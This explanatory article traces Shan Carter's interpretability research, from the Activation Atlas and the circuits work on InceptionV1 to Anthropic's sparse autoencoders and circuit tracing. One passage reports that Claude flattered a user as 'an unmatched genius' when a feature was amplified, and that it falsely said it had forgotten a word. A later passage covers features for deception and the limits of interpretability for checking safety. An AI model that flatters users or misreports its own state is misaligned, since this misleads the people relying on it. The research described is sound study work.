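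These studies examined images for individual detectors or classes, not activation atlases. An atlas shows images for averages of many activation vectors and uses a modified version of the method. The studies are still good reason to check an atlas image against photographs from the same grid cell. The baseball experiment avoids much of the problem because the team took only the idea from the generated image and tested it with photographs.

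Researchers have continued to improve the technique. *VITAL* (2025) introduced a method that matches the activations from generated images more closely to those from real ones. In a study with 58 people, its images were easier to understand than those from earlier methods.

### The problem with flat maps

UMAP and t-SNE, the two methods Carter's team used to arrange activations, have also drawn criticism, mostly from biologists. Scientists often use them to map thousands of cells by which genes are active in each. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbors in the original data with its 30 nearest neighbors on the map. The average Jaccard distance, a measure of how little two sets overlap, was consistently above 0.7, so a typical cell kept fewer than 14 of its 30 neighbors. They concluded that these maps were counterproductive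 even for exploring data.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, agreed that flat maps distort distances, but defended their use for exploration. A cell's neighbors on a map often differed from its neighbors in the original data, but they were usually cells of the same type. In three datasets, the neighbors on t-SNE and UMAP maps correctly predicted a cell's type more than 90% of the time, compared with less than 62% for two alternatives, one of which deliberately forced the data into the shape of an elephant. Lause and colleagues recommended using maps to form hypotheses, then checking those hypotheses in the original data.

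Losing some exact neighbors may do little harm to an activation atlas if each grid cell still combines similar activations. The results from biology make this plausible but can't establish it for neural networks. Distances between regions are less reliable, so a wide gap between animals and buildings on an atlas doesn't show that the network represents them very differently.

Theoretical work supports some of the criticism. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) examines how t-SNE can make groups look more distinct than they are. It also cites a proof that any method of drawing data in a fixed number of dimensions misrepresents neighborhoods for almost all possible datasets.

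People still use these maps widely and often misread them. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that analysts commonly interpreted the distances between groups even when their method did not preserve those distances. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* reports that t-SNE and UMAP remain central tools in biology for studying how cells develop and building reference atlases of cells. It also presents software that shows where a map has distorted the original distances.

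## What has Carter worked on at OpenAI and Anthropic?

Carter moved from Google to OpenAI between March 2019, when the Activation Atlas appeared, and March 10, 2020, when a *Distill* byline listed Carter at OpenAI. Carter later moved to Anthropic. At both companies, Carter worked with Olah and others on finding the steps a network goes through to reach its output, a harder problem than the atlas had addressed.

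### The Clarity team and "Zoom In"

*Zoom In*, published in March 2020, proposed studying a neural network one neuron and one connection at a time, much as early biologists studied cells. Carter wrote it with five other OpenAI researchers, Olah, Nick Cammarata, Ludwig Schubert, Gabriel Goh and Michael Petrov. A forum post credited the article to Olah and the rest of OpenAI's Clarity team. The group had spent thousands of hours looking at individual neurons, and took most of its examples from InceptionV1, the image classifier behind the Activation Atlas.

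Olah wrote most of the article, and Cammarata helped frame and revise it. According to the contribution note, Carter, Petrov, Schubert and Cammarata built software tools that made the research possible. The note credits the findings about particular neurons and circuits to Olah, Goh, Cammarata and Schubert.

Olah and colleagues made three claims, which they called speculative. The first is that features are the basic units of a neural network, and that each one corresponds to a direction in activation space, sometimes a single neuron. The second is that weighted connections join features into circuits, which people can also study and understand. The third is that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Olah and colleagues took the format from Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Schwann's third claim was badly wrong, but they thought it was still useful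 to state a strong version of an idea that might be false.

Their clearest example is a family of curve detectors in an early layer of InceptionV1. Each responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels at one angle, and together they cover all angles. The network builds them mainly from simpler curve and line detectors in the previous layer. A five-by-five grid of weights connects each simple detector to each full curve detector, with one weight for each nearby position in the image. When the two detectors have the same orientation, the large positive weights form a curve, and the weights around them are close to zero or slightly negative. The full detector is therefore most active when the simple one finds pieces of curve all along that path. Simple detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path, so they reduce the full detector's activation.

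The team gave seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves:

1. Feature visualization produced images of curves.
2. The photographs that activated a detector most strongly contained curves at the expected angle.
3. Artificial curves activated it too, but straight lines and sharp corners did not do so strongly.
4. As the team rotated a photograph, one detector's activation faded and the next one's rose.
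5. The incoming weights amounted to a sensible method for finding curves.
6. Later neurons used the output to detect circles, spirals and other curved shapes.
7. The team set all the weights by hand, following its own explanation, and got detectors that behaved much like the originals.

The seventh argument is probably the most convincing, because a mistaken explanation of the weights would be unlikely to produce a working copy. Only the first depends on feature visualization, so later criticism of that technique does not affect the others. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that the detectors might occasionally respond to something other than curves, and that they did not understand many of the smaller weights. The following year, in *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out the whole curve-detecting method from the weights and rebuilt it as an artificial network. Carter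 was third of the six authors.

The evidence for the third claim was much thinner, and the team called it anecdotal. Curve detectors had turned up in several other image networks, including AlexNet and VGG19, but nobody had yet compared whole circuits across networks.

"Zoom In" belonged to a series of *Distill* articles called the Circuits thread. ML Anthology lists Carter as an author of two more articles from 2020 on InceptionV1, "Curve Detectors" and "An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1", and of "Understanding RL Vision", which Jacob Hilton led. Carter is second in the citation for the whole series, Cammarata, Carter and colleagues' *Thread* (2020), but the names appear to be in alphabetical order, so the position is weak evidence of how much Carter contributed.

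### Why single neurons were a poor unit

Some neurons in InceptionV1 respond to unrelated things, such as cats and cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. These neurons make circuits hard to read. If two connected neurons each have five unrelated meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

Olah and colleagues found a case where the network seemed to create this mixture from a cleaner feature. One layer has a neuron that detects cars by combining windows above with wheels below. The next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. The researchers called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place, so later layers can usually distinguish them.

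Carter was at Anthropic by October 4, 2023, when the company's interpretability team published a possible solution. The team's 2022 papers "Toy Models of Superposition" and "Softmax Linear Units" don't list Carter as an author, which suggests but doesn't prove that Carter joined later.

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues studied a very small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The team had first tried to train models without such neurons, and they used a simple example to explain why this failed.

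Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off. Four features, A, B, C and D, are equally common, and each is always followed by its own word. If the neuron turns on only for A, the model predicts A's word perfectly but has to guess among three words the rest of the time. Its average error, by the standard measure for language models, is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two words, and its average error is ln 2, or about 0.69. That is lower, so training favors a neuron with two unrelated meanings.

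### Sparse autoencoders

Bricken and colleagues instead left the language model alone and trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on its activations. The autoencoder rewrites each activation vector **x** as a sum of features:

**x** ≈ **b** + f₁**d**₁ + f₂**d**₂ + … + fₙ**d**ₙ

Here **b** is a constant vector, each **d** is the direction of one feature, and each f is that feature's activation, which is zero or more. There can be many more features than neurons. The team focused on an autoencoder with 4,096 features for the 512 neurons.

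So many features can combine to reproduce the same vector in many different ways. Training therefore penalizes both the difference between the original vector and the sum, and the total activation of the features. The second penalty pushes the autoencoder to reproduce each vector with only a few active features. After the autoencoder was trained on eight billion samples, many of its features had a recognizable meaning, such as text in Arabic script. The team also used UMAP to arrange the features on a flat map, as Carter's group had done with activation vectors for the Activation Atlas.

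The team trained a second model from a different random starting point and looked for each feature's closest match, to check whether the features were more than a quirk of one model. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. This supports a limited form of the third claim of "Zoom In", since the two models had the same design and training data. Features that predicted places in Australia or Canada were also loosely similar to the "region neurons" that Goh, Carter and other OpenAI colleagues had reported in 2021 in a model trained on images and text. That study had also found neurons for particular people and emotions, but Bricken and colleagues saw no clear equivalent of the emotion neurons.

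Seven months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024). Their largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, but 65% of them were never active in a sample of ten million tokens (words or parts of words). Fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, even though the team had trained the autoencoder only on text.

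The team could also change Claude's behavior by setting a feature to an unusual level. When a user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses", Claude normally explained that it was an old idiom. With a feature for flattery set to five times its usual maximum, Claude called the user "an unmatched genius". In another test, the team asked Claude to forget a word, and Claude said it had, although its design makes this impossible. Turning up a feature for inner conflict made Claude repeat the word and explain that it could not forget it.

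Some features concerned deception, seeking power and biological weapons. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into this, because a model trained on huge amounts of human writing would be expected to represent lying, and representing lying is different from lying. They also had no way to tell whether they had found the right features, because training measures only how well the sum of the features matches the activations and how few features it uses. They thought their set was probably far from complete, and that finding every feature with current methods would take much more computing power than training the model.

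### Tracing one answer

A list of features does not explain how a model uses them. On March 27, 2025, the team published two papers on that problem, both co-authored by Carter. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) described a method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller commercial model.

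A language model of this kind has attention layers, which move information between words, and layers of neurons, which process it at each word. The team trained a cross-layer transcoder to replace the layers of neurons. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the neurons' outputs from their inputs, so its features can be used in place of the neurons. The version for Haiku had 30 million features.

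With the transcoder in place, a small research model chose the same next token as the original model in only about half of cases. So for each prompt they study, the researchers add correction terms for the transcoder's errors and copy the original model's attention patterns. The resulting model produces exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, though it may compute it differently.

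Copying the attention patterns also makes the input to each feature a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, the words of the prompt and the correction terms. A feature's contribution is its activation multiplied by the weight of its connection, much like the attribution scores in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. An attribution graph shows these contributions as lines between points. Even a short prompt can produce millions of lines, so a program removes the least important ones. This typically cuts the number of points to a tenth while losing about 20% of the behavior explained. Researchers then label the remaining points, usually hundreds, and group similar ones by hand.

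The introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku correctly completes with "Austin". A person would probably think of Texas first, but a model might have memorized that Dallas and Austin go together. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, the word "capital" activates features that favor naming a capital, and together these lead to "Austin". The graph also has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use the memorized association as well.

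Lindsey and colleagues then tested the graph on Haiku. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Haiku's answers changed to other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, found with a similar prompt about Oakland, its answer became "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, because a memorized link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced that answer.

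In another example, Haiku planned a rhyme. It had to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it started the second line. When the team suppressed "rabbit", Haiku wrote a different line ending in "habit". The team found features for planned words in about half of the poems it examined.

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even those explain only a small part of what the model was doing.

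The researchers also relied heavily on an interactive interface that lets them click on a feature to see examples of text that activate it, follow its strongest connections and group related features. Lindsey and colleagues found the raw graphs "not particularly useful" without the interface and called it one of their most important contributions. A trained user could sometimes spot the main mechanisms in under ten minutes, but Anthropic said understanding a prompt of only tens of words usually took a few hours.

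Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for making these graphs with other companies' open models. Participants in an Anthropic fellowship program led the project with Decode Research. The website Neuronpedia hosts a public version. The *circuit-tracer* library has the same interface as the original papers.

### Can people trust the labels?

*Towards Monosemanticity* and *Scaling Monosemanticity* reported that sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features. There are too many features for people to examine, so Anthropic has a second language model write a description of each one, then scores the description by how well a model can use it to predict the feature's activations. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) disputes that the features are interpretable, and argues that it is inconsistent to say many features match human concepts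 while conceding that some are not interpretable. Both statements can be true, but the brief claim repeated in both Anthropic papers omits how many features are not interpretable.

Anthropic's researchers have mislabeled features themselves. Ameisen and colleagues studied how Haiku adds two-digit numbers, a task small enough that they could check a feature on every possible problem. They had thought one feature meant that the sum ended in 5, but it responded to just one way of getting such a sum, adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. They expected labels to be less reliable for vaguer subjects, such as the many features involved in refusing a request.

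The team's main defense is that it treats labels and graphs as hypotheses and tests them by changing features in the original model. This is reasonable for the "Sacramento" result, where the prediction was specific and easy to check. It is weaker for individual labels, because the researchers usually change several features at once and choose the layer where the change has the greatest effect. Ameisen and colleagues could predict the effects of a change fairly well a few layers later, but much less well many layers later. Their graphs also don't show why a model attends to one word rather than another, because the method copies the attention patterns without analyzing them.

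Researchers disagree about how useful the features are in practice. Ameisen and colleagues cited work by others in which sparse autoencoders did poorly at classifying text and steering models. Templeton and colleagues had found that features usually steered Claude better than directions they calculated from the same few examples, but said their comparison was not rigorous.

These weaknesses matter most if a company wants to use the method to show that a model is safe. Lindsey and colleagues warned that the method could easily miss a dangerous process, so finding nothing wrong would be only modest evidence of safety. They called it a stepping stone and expected to replace it. Other researchers are trying to reduce the work involved. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) presents a way to automate the labeling. Anthropic has also developed natural language autoencoders, a method that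 trains Claude to translate its own internal activity into readable text.

### Carter's part at Anthropic

Carter is listed as an author on all four Anthropic papers described here, from October 2023 to March 2025, but other people are marked as their lead or core contributors. The graph interface clearly resembles Carter's earlier work, but being listed with more than 20 other authors is not evidence that Carter designed it. The papers' discussions of AI safety are joint statements, and Carter does not appear to have published separate views on AI safety, risk or governance.
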